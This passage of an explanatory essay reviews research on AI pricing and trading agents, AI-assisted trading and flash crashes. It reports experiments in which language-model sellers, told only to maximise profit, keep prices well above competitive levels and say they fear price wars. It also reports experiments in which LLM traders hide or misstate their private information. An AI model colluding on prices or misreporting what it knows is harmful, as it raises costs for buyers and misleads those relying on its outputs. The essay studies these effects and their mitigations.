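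Adoption is known here rather than guessed, which is an advantage over the German study. The coordination is still inferred, and that inference depends on how well the model captures what tenants want and what landlords' costs are. It is also not quite algorithmic collusion, since a shared supplier can pass information between competitors. The US Justice Department's case against RealPage, which sells such software, concerned the company's use of competitors' nonpublic data, according to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026).

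Fish and colleagues cite a study of the wider economy by Adams and colleagues (2026), which uses job advertisements to track firms' adoption of AI pricing. AI-related jobs have grown more than tenfold as a share of pricing jobs since 2010, and markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. However, those firms may be growing more profitable for other reasons.

The German study comes closest to what the simulations predicted. It is one market, though, and the software predates language models.

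### Language models in the same market

Language models need no training on the market in question, so the most practical objection to the Q-learning results does not apply to them. Some firms have begun to use generative AI for pricing, including Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace.

Fish and colleagues tested GPT-4 in the market that Calvano and colleagues had built, where the competitive price for two sellers is 1.47 and a monopolist would charge 1.92. Each agent received its cost, the prices and its own sales and profits from the last 100 periods, and the notes it had written to itself the period before. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit. They did not mention collusion, explain how demand worked or reveal that its rival was software.

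The researchers tested two versions of the instructions, running 21 markets of 300 periods with each. The cautious prompt added that the agent should not undermine profitability. The bolder prompt invited risky experiments and mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually leads to more sales. With the bolder prompt, prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods, and the sellers captured about 55% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. With the cautious prompt, prices were substantially higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits came close to the monopoly level.

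When the researchers asked agents with the cautious prompt whether a lower price would usually sell more, they answered yes 20 times out of 20, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the difference. Telling agents that profit now is better than profit later barely changed the average price, which was 1.685.

Newer models can still set prices above the competitive level. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the cautious-prompt test on GPT-5.2 with reasoning set to high. The average price was 1.79, and profits were about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, found a weaker effect with DeepSeek-V3.1. The cautious prompt again led to higher prices than the bolder one, and 76% of markets using it ended above the competitive price. With the bolder prompt, the average was below the competitive price,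 so whether prices exceeded that level depended on both the model and the wording of the prompt.

### Whether the agents fear a price war

The agents write down their plans, so researchers can look there for the reasons behind a price. Fish and colleagues split the plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war. By their measure of meaning, 221 of these were about avoiding one, and agents given the cautious prompt wrote more of them.

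A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so the researchers tested whether those reasons affected prices. They rewound the simulations to an early period, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, the price rose by about 0.04, or roughly 5% of the monopoly markup. The procedure also erased the agent's other notes, and that alone might have raised the price. But implanting sentences about undercutting in the same way lowered the price by about as much. The stated concern about price wars therefore influences prices, though the measured effect is small compared with the gap between the competitive price and what these agents charged.

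There is less evidence that a price cut would start a price war. When a rival's price was ten cents lower, an agent's next price was on average about one cent lower with the cautious prompt and about a fifth of a cent lower with the bolder one. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners reacted far more strongly to a forced cut. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Fish and colleagues measured responses to ordinary price movements, and a large deliberate cut might provoke a stronger response. It is still possible that language-model sellers keep prices high because they fear retaliation that mostly would not happen.

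If so, a bolder seller could profit by undercutting them. When Fish and colleagues paired the two prompts, the agent with the bolder prompt charged less and earned more than its cautious rival. The cautious agent charged less than it did against a copy of itself, but both prices stayed above the competitive level.

### Unequal sellers and larger markets

Real competitors rarely use identical software with identical instructions. Keppo and colleagues tested what happens when these differ, using an open 32-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek. They ran ten markets for each condition and stopped a run early if the sellers' prices stayed within 5% of one another for 100 periods.

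They compared every result with 1.47, but that is the competitive price for two sellers, and it falls as more join. In this market the competitive price satisfies

price = cost + 0.25 / (1 − s)

where s is one seller's share of all potential customers, including those who buy nothing, and 0.25 reflects how different the products are. A smaller share means a smaller markup. Solving the equation with a cost of 1 gives 1.37 for three sellers, 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five. The last column of the table uses these figures.

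| Sellers in the market | Average price | Competitive price | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% |
| One patient, one that values only current profit | 1.62 | 1.47 | 10% |
| One that cannot see its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 1.47 | 7% |
| Large model against a smaller one | 1.78 | 1.47 | 21% |
| Language model against a Q-learner that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 1.47 | 2% |
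| Language model against a Q-learner that is still learning | 1.58 | 1.47 | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% |
| Four patient agents | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% |
| Five patient agents | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% |

When the agents differed in patience, the markup over the competitive price fell by roughly half, and when they differed in information, it fell by two-thirds. In one typical run, the agent that could not see its rival's prices kept its own price steady at about 1.60, and the better-informed agent settled just below that. This supports the view that sellers need to observe one another to keep prices high. A difference in model size slowed the process but had almost no other effect.

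Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion breaks down with five sellers and when a language model faces a Q-learner. They tested for collusion by checking whether prices settled close together, but prices can stay high without doing so. With five sellers, prices were still 15% above the right benchmark. That figure is probably an underestimate, because in markets that never settled the researchers recorded the lowest price in the final period. Three sellers charged 2.00, the same price a perfect cartel would charge in that market.

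The results changed again when Keppo and colleagues repeated some of the tests with GPT-5-mini. Two patient agents charged 2.31, well above the monopoly price. Unequal patience lowered the price to 2.00 and unequal information lowered it to 2.09. These effects were in the same direction as before, but both prices were still above the monopoly price. In every test of unequal patience or unequal information, the differences between sellers weakened collusion but did not make prices competitive.

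### Mixing models from different companies

Differences between companies' models have less predictable effects. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran markets of four sellers using the cheapest models from four providers, with reasoning at its lowest setting and 20 runs for each combination. When all four sellers used the same model, Claude captured 79% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit, Gemini 72% and DeepSeek 24%. GPT sellers earned less than they would have under competition because their average price of 2.62, far above the monopoly price of 2.05, drove customers away.

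On average, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than uniform ones. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers captured 92% of the gap, more than either model did alone, while a market with one seller from each of the four models captured 2%. Most of these differences could be due to chance after correcting for the number of comparisons, and the four-model market is the clearest exception. Lee also notes that the ranking of the models will not last, since providers replace them every few months.

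Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. They cut their prices for about 30 periods and then almost stopped changing them. After that, when a rival newly undercut them, they cut their own prices only about one time in five. Prices seem to have stayed high more because of inertia than because sellers punished undercutting, which is close to what Abada and Lambin suspected of simpler algorithms.

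A seller could take advantage of this. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, DeepSeek charged an average of 1.79 and Gemini 1.85, and DeepSeek captured 87% of the profit gap, compared with 59% for Gemini. By Lee's calculation, a seller that dropped to 1.50 while three rivals held the monopoly price would raise its own profit by about 70%. The optimists' mechanism should work here, because undercutting is profitable and goes largely unpunished. But no seller was willing to undercut by more than a few cents. DeepSeek earned more by pricing just below its rivals, which left customers paying almost as much as before.

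Prices also depend on what information a firm gives its agent and how often the agent makes a new decision. In Bichler and colleagues' market, agents that saw a full list of past prices, including their rival's, and set a new price every period kept prices high, even though the cheapest seller took every sale. When agents saw only a summary of their own profits and revised their strategy every 25 periods, two of them moved towards competitive prices. The second arrangement is much cheaper to run, so firms that sell low-value goods may choose it for reasons unrelated to competition.

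Instructions not to collude have worked in some experiments and failed in others. With two patient GPT-5-mini sellers, a simple instruction lowered the price to 1.04, barely above cost. In Garra's tests, a warning in the prompt reduced high prices without eliminating them. Charging the agents for the expected damages of high prices worked better, and adding a third seller that priced at random worked best. Lee cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) in which a prohibition in the prompt had no effect on sellers that chose quantities rather than prices.

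All these markets had a single product, fixed costs and a few hundred periods. They show that off-the-shelf models can price well above the competitive level when given ordinary instructions, but the result depends on the model, the wording of the instructions, the number of sellers and what each seller sees. Nobody yet knows which of these combinations firms use.

### What a collusive price stops telling buyers

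If sellers have stopped competing, Hayek's manufacturer may cut back on tin even though nothing is scarce. Suppose she buys at 1.80, the price that two patient agents charged, and assumes that the market is competitive. She would work backwards through the formula above and conclude that the product costs about 1.38 to make, when it actually costs 1.00.

A high price could still tell her when costs change, provided that it moved one for one with them. In this market, sellers acting together would do best to charge

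price = cost + 0.25 / (1 − total share)

where the total share is the fraction of potential customers who buy from any of them. If cost rises from 1.00 to 1.10, the competitive price for two sellers rises by nine cents, from 1.47 to 1.56. The joint monopoly price rises by less than three cents, from about 1.92 to 1.95. At the higher price many customers are already close to buying nothing, so the sellers absorb most of the increase.

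Smaller price responses to cost are harder to detect among price movements that have other causes. If those movements left the competitive price with an informativeness of 90% about cost, the same amount of noise would leave the monopoly price with an informativeness of only about 47%.

These figures depend heavily on how demand responds to price. With straight-line demand, the two shops in the example would pass on two-thirds of a cost increase if they competed and half if they charged the monopoly price. If a given percentage change in price always changes demand by the same percentage, a monopolist passes on more than the whole increase. Theory therefore doesn't settle whether collusive prices follow costs less closely. The formulas also assume that sellers have found the most profitable joint price. Lee's Gemini sellers sometimes stopped changing their prices at 3.00, and agents whose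 prices have nearly stopped changing might not react to a small cost change at all. Colliard and colleagues' dealers likewise failed to pass on a fall in their costs.

The language-model experiments cannot answer the question because costs never changed in them, but they show how much prices can vary for reasons other than scarcity. Cost and demand were the same in all of Lee's markets, yet the average price depended on which models the sellers used, ranging from 1.41 with four different models to 2.62 with four GPT sellers. A buyer who assumed 2.62 was a competitive price would infer a cost of about 2.35, more than twice the true figure.

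The best field evidence, from Calder-Wang and Kim, is more encouraging on this point. Buildings that used the rental software raised rents more in booms and cut them more in downturns than other buildings nearby, so their rents followed local demand more closely, even though the researchers estimate that coordination also pushed them up. Software may thus make prices more informative about scarcity while moving them further from the competitive level. A tenant could still tell from rents that flats had become scarcer, but she would overestimate how scarce they were. The study provides little evidence on whether landlords pass on a fall in their own costs.

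### Records that would settle the question

The German study had good data on prices and wholesale fuel costs but had to guess which sellers used pricing software. Calder-Wang and Kim knew who used it but had to estimate costs. To settle the question, researchers need cost data from a single market, along with records of when each seller there adopted the software, which product it bought, and which rivals' data that product could access. Vendors have such records, and courts can order vendors to disclose them.

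With those records, researchers could check whether margins rise only when the last independent rival adopts the software, and whether they rise as much when rivals use different vendors. They could also study how rivals respond when an outage or a typing mistake cuts one seller's price for a day. If rivals make deep cuts and prices then climb back, the software has learned to punish price cuts. If rivals hardly react and the seller gains customers, inertia is keeping the price high, and a newcomer could correct it.

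Researchers could test how much information prices still carry by comparing how quickly and fully sellers passed on increases and decreases in wholesale costs before and after adopting pricing software. All of this requires comparison with sellers that have not yet adopted the software, and they become harder to find as it spreads. There is little public data on language models because firms have not been using them to set prices for long.

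## Do AI traders add new information to prices?

Hayek valued prices because they combine facts scattered among many people. AI traders could help by finding facts that nobody has traded on yet, or by working out what other traders know and passing it on. Laboratory markets test the second ability fairly directly. Evidence on the first comes from real stock markets, where researchers can rarely see who knew what.

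### How one trader reads another's knowledge

In Galanis's experiment, three language models trade a contract that pays £1 if a fictional company's profits pass a target and nothing if they don't. Whether it pays depends on three yes-or-no facts, such as whether sales in a certain country will exceed a million, and each fact is equally likely to be a yes or a no. Each trader privately knows some of the relevant information, and together they know enough to determine whether the contract will pay. The traders take turns, and each sees the earlier trades.

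An automatic market maker takes the other side of every trade. If the contract pays, a trader who has moved its price earns

£100 × ln(new price / old price)

If the contract doesn't pay, the same formula applies to the price of the opposite contract. If the price is 0.50 and a trader thinks the contract has a 75% chance of paying, she earns about £13 on average by moving the price to 0.75. Moving it to 0.95 loses her about £9 on average, because she loses £230 whenever the contract fails to pay. A trader who thinks only about her current turn does best to set the price at the probability she believes is right, and the others can then read her belief from the price.

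In the structure that Galanis calls Hard, the contract pays only if all three facts are yes, and each trader knows one of them. The first trader sees a yes. The other two facts are both yes a quarter of the time, so she sets the price at 0.25. She would have set it at zero if she had seen a no, so the second trader can infer that she saw a yes. He also sees a yes and raises the price to 0.50. The third trader works out that both others saw a yes, and she sees one too, so she moves the price to 1. If she had ignored the earlier prices, she would have set it back to 0.25.

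The Very Hard structure requires traders to learn from a price that doesn't move. Each of three traders has one fact attached to her name, and she knows the other two traders' facts but not her own. The contract pays only if exactly two facts are yes. All three are yes, so it pays nothing. Each trader sees two yeses and gives the contract a 50% chance of paying. The first trader sets the price at 0.50, from which the others can infer that she didn't see two noes. The second leaves it there. The third can then work out her own fact. If it were a no, the second trader would have seen that no and inferred from the first price that his own fact was a yes. He would also have seen that the first trader's fact was a yes, so he would have known that exactly two facts were yes and moved the price to 1. Since he didn't, the third trader's fact must be a yes, and the contract is worthless.

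This is a version of a well-known logic puzzle about people who can see everyone's hat except their own. The models could describe the puzzle fairly accurately when Galanis asked about it separately, but they showed no sign of recognising it in their written reasons for trading.

### How well the language models did

Galanis ran 1,772 markets in the first wave, in January 2026, using eight models in twelve teams. The median market probability of the correct outcome was 0.91 overall, close to 1 in the two easier structures, 0.73 in the Hard structure and 0.5 in the Very Hard one. Each trader in the Very Hard structure would have reached 0.5 from its own two facts, so trading in the typical market there added nothing to the information a single trader already had.

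The two easier structures also require less inference than the traders' success on them suggests. In the Easy structure, the contract pays if two of the three facts are yes, so a trader who knows one fact needs to learn only one more. In the Medium structure, all three must be yes and the third trader sees a no, so she knows the contract is worthless without inferring anything from the price.

Most markets in the first wave did well, but a minority finished almost certain of the wrong answer. The median squared error was only 0.007, but these bad markets raised the average to 0.266, slightly worse than the 0.25 that a price stuck at 0.50 would have scored.

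The 0.73 in the Hard structure may exaggerate how much the models inferred. Galanis used the same true facts every time, so the contract always paid in the Hard structure and never did in the Very Hard one. The least capable teams pushed the price towards 0.75 in both, so their prices didn't show whether the contract would pay. A price of 0.75 still counts as fairly accurate in the Hard structure, because the contract always paid there.

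Accuracy did not improve when the models traded for longer, were told to plan ahead, or could post public comments. Every market would have been solved if all the models had stated what they knew, but they tended not to. Their private explanations averaged 84 words and their public comments 40, and they hid or misstated their facts more often in the harder structures. When Galanis ran another 1,728 markets and told the models the results of the first wave, prices did not improve and the models became more secretive.

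Their secrecy wasn't a good strategy either. A trader loses nothing by revealing what she knows on her last turn, but the first two traders revealed little or no more on theirs. Disclosure rose instead in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the possible lengths of a market, even when the trader in round 6 had another turn to come. These models seem to have held back partly out of habit, whereas Dou and colleagues' algorithms learned to hold back because it was profitable.

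The traders lost £46 each on average, whereas they would have earned an average of £25 each from the market maker if everyone had traded as theory recommends. More capable models earned more, but any given model earned less when its team was more capable. The experiment did not let anyone leave, whereas in a real market, as the optimists argue, owners would eventually withdraw agents that lost money.

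### More capable models and mixed teams

Galanis scored the models on an index of general capability, and their scores ranged from 7 to 46. Teams of higher-scoring models had smaller errors on average, but their median market was no more accurate. The improvement came from the worst markets. More capable models were less likely to push the price to 1 when the contract was worthless, or to 0 when it was about to pay out.

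Eight of the twelve teams consisted of three copies of one model, and the other four mixed models. Galanis tested mixing by comparing teams by how much their members' capability scores varied. Greater variation had no detectable effect on the average or median market in the first wave, but it was associated with smaller errors in the worst fifth.

This is weak evidence about whether mixed teams avoid shared mistakes. The measure records differences in capability, so three equally capable models from three companies would count as having no variety, even if they reasoned in different ways. There were also only four mixed teams, each trading in a fixed order, so it is hard to separate the benefit of variety from the effect of having one strong model in a useful position.

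In April 2026 Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then among the most capable models. Three teams each used a single model, and the fourth had one of each. The table compares these teams with the four most capable ones from January by the share of markets whose final price was within 0.1 of the correct value.

| Structure | Best four teams, January | Four teams, April |
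|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very Hard | 22.2% | 16.7% |

The newer models did better in every structure except Very Hard, which needs the most reasoning about other traders. In that structure, the markets failed in a different way. Across all the January teams, 30.3% of Very Hard markets ended with a price within 0.1 of the wrong answer, and 37.6% ended near 0.5. In April, 10.4% ended that close to the wrong answer, and 66.0% ended near 0.5. A company manager who relied on the April prices would have been misled less often, but would usually have learned nothing.

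The April run did not include the more capable models released since then, and the best models may now be able to solve the Very Hard structure. Within three months, models went from failing often on the Medium structure to not failing at all, so the April results are a poor guide to what models can solve today.

### What people manage

Prices set by human traders also leave out much of what the traders know. Page and Siemroth (2021), in *How Much Information Is Incorporated into Financial Asset Prices?*, analysed 664 experimental markets from five earlier studies. Because the experimenters had given the traders their information, Page and Siemroth could estimate how much of it reached the price. Prices reflected almost all of the public information but less than half of the private information.

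That figure can't be compared directly with Galanis's results, because Page and Siemroth measured the share of information that prices took in, while Galanis measured how far the final price was from the truth. The markets also had different rules, and no people traded in Galanis's. But people set a low enough standard that replacing them with language models would not necessarily make prices less informative.

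People also struggle with long chains of reasoning about others. Galanis cites Kneeland (2015), who used games designed to measure this and estimated that 93% of people act rationally themselves, but only 44% can handle three levels of reasoning about one another's rationality and 22% can handle four. The January models failed at about the same depth.

Language models do better than people when traders can calculate an asset's value and only need to stick to it. In the classic bubble experiment, people repeatedly bid an asset's price far above what it will pay out. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports that language models priced the asset close to its value and showed little tendency to form bubbles. Galanis also cites Saxena and colleagues (2026), who found more varied behaviour, including some speculative bubbles. A trader can avoid a bubble without learning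 anything from the others, so the models may be better at ignoring other traders' excitement than at learning what those traders know.

### Why faster trading can mean less research

The traders in all these experiments receive their private information. In a real market, somebody has to find it, which costs money. Earlier studies found that algorithms helped prices reflect information quickly, but prices can only reflect information that somebody has found.

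Suppose an analyst surveys a retailer's customers for $150,000 and concludes that its shares, now at $20, are worth $22. She buys 200,000 shares gradually, at an average of $20.50, and makes $300,000 before the cost of the survey. If algorithms detect her buying and raise the price ahead of her, she pays $21.40 on average and makes only $120,000, which doesn't cover the survey. The first time, the price reaches $22 sooner. But she then stops commissioning surveys, and the next time shares worth $22 trade at $20, they stay there until the company reports its earnings.

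Weller (2018), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?*, looked for this effect in American share prices before scheduled company announcements, using 54,879 stock-quarters (one company's shares in one quarter). To measure information, the study compared how far the price moved before an announcement with how far it moved afterwards. If a share rises by 10% in total and six percentage points of that rise come before the announcement, traders had already discovered 60% of the news.

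Prices contained 9–13% less information for each additional standard deviation of algorithmic trading, and the loss appeared as early as a month before the announcement. In the example, 60% would fall to roughly 52–55%. This loss matters to anyone who relies on prices between announcements, though most of the information remains.

Stocks that attract more algorithms may differ in other ways that discourage research, so an experiment by the American securities regulator is a useful check. The regulator randomly selected stocks for a larger minimum price step, which makes some fast trading strategies less profitable. According to *Tick Size Tolls*, algorithmic trading in these stocks fell, and prices before earnings announcements predicted the earnings better. More people also looked up the companies' filings on the regulator's website.

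The randomisation makes this good evidence that the change in trading rules caused the extra research. It is less clear that the algorithms' absence caused it, since larger price steps also change what every other trader pays. At least part of the improvement may also have come from people analysing public filings more carefully rather than discovering new facts.

The algorithms in both studies predate language models, which could strengthen or weaken the analyst's incentive to collect and trade on new information. Cheaper research tools would let her profit even if algorithms reduced her trading gains. But software better at spotting informed buyers would reduce those gains further. Shimao's model also suggests that she would trade less on her survey if AI already gave her a good forecast from public data.

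### What happens when ChatGPT goes down

Only a handful of studies have examined how generative AI affects the information in real share prices, and their findings conflict. Several look at trading during ChatGPT outages. The technical faults behind these outages are unrelated to the stock market, so any change in trading during an outage probably results from the loss of the tool.

The best-known outage study, from Singapore Management University, found that trading volume fell by roughly 10% of its average during outages. According to the study's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025), volume fell more for companies that had just released news. Trades also moved prices less during outages, which in Kyle's model suggests that the traders who dropped out were better informed than those who stayed. The study found that trading with generative AI made prices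 more informative in the long run.

*Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* likewise finds that prices absorbed information more slowly during outages. In the paper's model, the first users bring information into the price, but their correlated errors grow as more people adopt the tools, until further adoption makes the market less efficient. The outages are evidence of a benefit at today's level of use, but they can't show how much more adoption it would take to reverse it.

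*GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that generative AI leads amateur investors to make the same mistakes at the same time, so errors that once cancelled out now move prices. Both conclusions could be true if ChatGPT helps professionals who trade on company news and also makes amateurs' trades more alike. The net effect on prices would then depend on which group trades more in a given share.

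A study of AI-written content on online investment forums from 2022 to 2024 supports this split (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025). AI content helped prices absorb information on Seeking Alpha, where editors select the articles, but it encouraged discussion and uninformed trading on the Reddit forum WallStreetBets, which had no such filter. Since the two sites attract different people, the effect of AI probably depends a lot on what its users already wanted to do.

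Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 lasted longer than an outage and affected analysts as well as traders. According to *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), during the ban analysts' forecasts became less accurate, the gap between buying and selling prices widened, and share prices reacted more strongly to earnings announcements. In the paper's interpretation, the stronger reactions are a sign of lower efficiency, because prices already reflected less of the news when it was announced.

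Sheng and colleagues took almost the opposite view. They read the strong reactions in shares held by AI-reliant hedge funds as a sign that prices were absorbing the news faster. A large price movement on the day of an announcement may mean that little information had reached the price beforehand, that investors understood the news unusually quickly, or both. Researchers need to look at prices before and after the announcement to distinguish these explanations.

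Part of the gain from these tools clearly comes from better use of published text. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) found that GPT-4 could predict how share prices would drift after a news headline, especially for small companies and bad news. Profits from trading on its predictions declined as more investors adopted language models, which suggests that prices had begun to reflect headlines faster.

Real market prices seem to have more public information left to absorb. Lehner and Lopez-Lira (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Time Capsule*, used older models whose training data stopped at a fixed date. From public text written before that date, the models extracted information about companies' later results and share returns that standard valuation measures had missed. In laboratory markets, prices reflect nearly all public information, but that information may be a single sentence that every trader has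 read. Real investors face far more text than anyone can read, so AI could make prices considerably more informative without finding new facts.

The main gap in the field evidence is whether AI traders add new information to prices. If prices become more informative when ChatGPT is available, they may reflect facts that nobody had traded on before, or only better analysis of facts that were already public. Researchers can't tell which from an outage lasting a few hours, or learn from it whether investors who use AI all year send fewer people to visit suppliers.

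### Whether other investors would make up the difference

If AI agents made some investors less willing to trade against wrong prices, the optimists would expect others to take their place. Stockholm School of Economics' *Passive Investing Is Reshaping the Stock Market* summarises this view with an analogy: if you stop looking for $20 bills on the floor, someone else will pick them up.

In *How Competitive Is the Stock Market?*, Haddad, Huebner and Loualiche (2025) estimated how strongly each institutional investor's purchases of American shares respond to a change in price, and whether an investor responds more strongly when others respond less. Investors do respond more strongly, but this makes up for only two-thirds of the reduction in the others' response.

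A simplified version of their argument shows where such a fraction comes from. Suppose each investor increases her own response by χ units for every unit that the market's average response falls. If the original change would have lowered the average by D, the eventual fall, F, satisfies

F = D − χF, so F = D / (1 + χ)

χ ranges from 0, when there is no reaction and the whole loss remains, to infinity, when competition is perfect and none of the loss remains. When χ is 2, two-thirds of the loss is made up.

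Suppose 30% of the money in a market moves to AI agents that share a valuation error and so stop trading against it. If the Haddad estimate carries over, the remaining investors respond about 29% more strongly, which makes up 20 of the lost 30 percentage points. The market's total response then falls by 10%, and a given wave of mistaken buying moves the price about 11% further than before. If 60% of the money moved, the remaining investors would respond twice as strongly, and the price would still move 25% further.

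Applying the estimate to the second case stretches it a long way. Haddad and colleagues were interested mainly in passive investing, meaning funds that buy every share in an index whatever its price. An index fund doesn't correct the price of an overpriced share, but it doesn't single that share out to buy either. AI agents with a shared error would also do some of the mistaken buying, so fewer investors would be left to counter more of it.

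Stronger trading also can't replace missing facts. The estimate measures how investors respond to prices, and they can respond more strongly without learning anything new about the company. If the analyst in the earlier example stops surveying customers, other investors may trade more aggressively whenever the price moves away from $20. Their trades would push it back toward $20, because none of them knows that the shares are worth $22.

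## Do flash crashes show prices correcting themselves?

A flash crash is a very large price fall that mostly reverses within minutes or hours. Flash crashes are a useful test of whether markets correct errors because they are obvious to everyone soon after they happen, while a share that trades at $20 when it is worth $22 draws little attention. However, slower errors may never show up as crashes.

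The rebound after a flash crash can be read as a price correcting itself. The price was far too low, people could profit by buying, and it went back up. But the price may have fallen so far because, for a few minutes, almost nobody with an independent view of the asset's value was buying. Both can be true of the same crash, since buyers may leave and come back. It then matters why they left, and whether they returned on their own or because a rule interrupted trading.

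### The crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented flash crash happened in the United States on May 6, 2010. Almost five months later, two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published a reconstruction, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. Share prices had already fallen that day, amid worries about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. a fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the company was selling them to protect itself against further falls.

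The company used a fixed-rule algorithm that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how quickly the sale went. Such a rule sells more when trading is heavy, as if heavy trading meant there were plenty of buyers.

High-frequency firms were among the first to buy, and they built up a position of about 3,300 contracts. These firms rarely hold contracts for long, so they soon began to sell, and because there were few other buyers, they sold largely to one another. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

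This passing around raised trading volume without bringing in new buyers. If volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, an algorithm that sells 9% of volume raises its sales from 900 a minute to 4,500. The algorithm used volume to gauge how much the market could absorb, but its own sales affected that measure, because volume included contracts it had already sold as they moved from one firm to the next.

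The E-Mini's price fell about 3% in the four minutes from 2:41, then another 1.7% in 15 seconds. By then the buy orders waiting in the market had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of their level that morning.

In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined records of individual trades and found that the fast firms traded in much the same way during the crash as on the three days before it, which suggests that they had not panicked. These firms had never been willing to hold many contracts, and investors with longer horizons normally buy the contracts from them. Between 2:32 and 2:45 on 6 May, the longer-term investors who were selling sold a net total of over 80,000 contracts, while those who were buying took only about 50,000.

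The corrections that Brogaard and colleagues credited to such firms took only seconds, and did not require them to hold 30,000 unwanted contracts.

In 2015 American authorities also charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, which made the market look weaker than it was. He pleaded guilty the following year. How much his orders contributed to the crash is still disputed.

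### What ended the fall

At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's software stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds because further orders could have pushed the price down too far at once. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise.

The large seller's algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, and it sold the other 40,000 or so in the next six minutes while the price recovered. The market could absorb this larger part of the order because there were now more willing buyers.

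Five seconds is too short for anyone to work out the value of 500 companies, so the pause probably broke the chain of firms reselling to one another and gave buyers a moment to place orders. The regulators reported that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the pause, but one event can't show whether the price would have rebounded without it. It is fairest to say that traders corrected the price after an outside rule gave them the chance.

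Individual shares crashed differently. Many market makers' systems had stopped automatically because large price movements triggered internal limits that give staff time to check for faulty data. This precaution was sensible for each firm, but so many systems stopped at once that some shares had almost no real buyers. Orders to sell at any price were then filled at stub quotes, placeholder bids that dealers posted only because they had to quote a price. Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, sold for a cent.

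By about 3 p.m. most shares were trading near sensible prices again. The market makers had returned after checking their systems, without a market-wide halt. This part of the episode fits the optimists' reading better, although prices had become so absurd because the same firms had withdrawn.

Trading alone didn't fix the worst prices, so the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at least 60% away from the 2:40 prices. This protected people who had sold for a cent, but it also took away the reward for buying when nobody else would. Suppose a trader buys 100 shares at $12 that traded at $40 a few minutes earlier, and sells them at $38 as the price recovers. If the exchange cancels only her purchase, she has sold 100 shares that she doesn't own. Buying them back at $40 costs her $200 more than she received for selling them. The regulators acknowledged that uncertainty about which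 trades will be cancelled can make people less willing to buy in a crash.

Most of the earlier decline did not reverse, and the Dow Jones index closed about 3% lower. In hindsight, we can use the reversal to separate the brief error from the rest of the day's losses, but a company manager who looked at her share price at 2:46 could not yet know how much of the fall would reverse.

### A false tweet and a discounted token

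On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 fell about 1% within minutes, then recovered within a few more, after the AP and the White House denied the story.

Of the three cases, this one most clearly shows an independent error signal correcting prices. Reporters at the White House could see that nothing had exploded, and their information did not come from the tweet or from share prices. Traders who believed them could profit by buying. The correction was fast because the fact was easy to check. A false claim about a company's future sales might move a price just as quickly, but nobody could check it by direct observation.

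The crypto crash of 10 October 2025 lacked such a check at a crucial point. Cryptocurrencies fell after President Trump announced new tariffs on Chinese goods, and exchanges forcibly closed more than $19 billion of positions that customers had taken with borrowed money, according to widely quoted figures from the data company CoinGlass. On Binance, the largest exchange, a token called USDe that normally trades at about a dollar fell to around 65 cents, but it stayed much closer to a dollar elsewhere.

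Some customers had pledged USDe as collateral for their loans, and Binance valued that collateral largely from prices on its own market, with little check against prices elsewhere. Suppose a customer pledges 1,000 tokens and has to keep at least $800 of collateral. She has enough at the price elsewhere, but at Binance's price of 65 cents her tokens count for only $650. The exchange then sells her position, which can push that price down further.

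Binance disputes that this caused the wider crash. It says the general market reached its low at about 21:20 UTC, while the token's largest fall came after 21:36. If that timing is right, the pricing rule did not start the panic, though it harmed customers who had pledged the token. Binance later paid affected users about $283 million in compensation and said it would give more weight to redemption values when pricing some of the tokens involved.

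Several exchanges also closed profitable positions, which an exchange may do to balance its books when a bankrupt customer's losses exceed the exchange's reserves. Shleifer and Vishny argued that a correct trader can run out of money before the price corrects, but people who had correctly bet on this fall lost their positions while their bets were making money. USDe soon returned to about a dollar, but bitcoin recovered only part of its loss over the following day, so only some of the fall was clearly an error.

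### Market falls in 2026

All of these crashes involved older software. Several markets also fell sharply in 2026, but the summary of the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), published in November, explains the falls by familiar mechanisms and does not attribute any of them to AI agents. Shares in AI companies dropped after the American midterm elections, and hedge funds that were reducing their borrowing sold more of them. Hedge funds also contributed to a rise in French government bond yields. In South Korea, leveraged exchange-traded funds amplified falls in share prices.

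That is weak evidence that AI agents had no part in the crashes. Investigators in 2010 could see which account made each E-Mini trade, but an investigator could not tell from the account alone whether a person or an AI agent had made the decision.

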